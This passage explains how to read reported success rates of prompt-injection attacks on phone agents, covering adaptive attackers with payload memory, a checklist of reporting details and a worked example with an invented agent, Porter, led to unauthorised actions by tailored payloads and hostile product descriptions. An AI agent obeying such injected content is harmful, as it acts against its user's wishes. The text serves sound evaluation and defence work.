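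Giving attackers the same number of attempts doesn't make a comparison fair if one has more information or learns faster. Jin and colleagues limited the three attackers that revise their payloads (MobileProbe, PAIR and Genesis) to 15 runs per case, but MobileProbe also keeps a memory of payloads that worked on earlier errands. If that memory carried over from one agent to the next, the agent tested last would face MobileProbe with its largest store of payloads. A fair comparison would start each search with the same memory.

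### What to look for in a reported rate

A reader who comes across an attack success rate should look for these facts:

- the version of the agent, and the safeguards that were active
- the number of cases and runs, and how often the agent met the payload
- what counted as success, and who or what judged it
- the authorisation protocol behind the labels
- what the attacker knew, what feedback he got and how many tries he had
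- whether the rate is for one try, for any success within several, or for new runs of a payload that had already worked
- whether the attacker used one payload for all errands or a different one for each
- whether the screen could change while the agent was deciding

Suppose a company announces that attacks on Porter, an invented phone agent, succeed 3% of the time. The company ran 200 errands once each with prewritten payloads, and Porter carried out the attacker's goal in six. With so few successes, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 6%. Porter encountered the payload in only 120 runs, so the success rate among those runs is 5%. An attacker who sent the same payloads 15 times would succeed at least once on 3% to 37% of the errands, where the upper figure assumes that repeated attempts are independent.

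An independent team then attacks the same version of Porter on the same 200 errands. The team knows what the user has asked for and can revise its payload over 15 live runs per errand. It reports success in 100 errands, or 50%. Human reviewers watch the recordings and find that the judging model was wrong in 10 of the 100. In another 20, a more lenient protocol would have permitted Porter's action. This leaves 70 errands, or 35% of the 200, in which the team clearly got Porter to do something unauthorised.

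The team replays the winning payloads from those 70 errands on new runs, and 60% of the replays succeed. An attacker who had rehearsed each errand this thoroughly and then sent his payload once would therefore succeed in about 21% of the 200 errands. A seller who can't tailor his payload to each errand would do worse, since the team's best single payload, used on all 200, succeeds in 16, or 8%.

The 21% is most relevant to someone an attacker has singled out and studied, as is the chance that the attacker will send more than one message. The 8% is more relevant to users who might come across a hostile product description while shopping. If the team switched off a confirmation step that customers normally have, both rates would probably be lower for customers. But if no other app could come to the front during the runs, neither figure includes the risk that a tap meant for the calendar lands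 on "Send" in the mail app.
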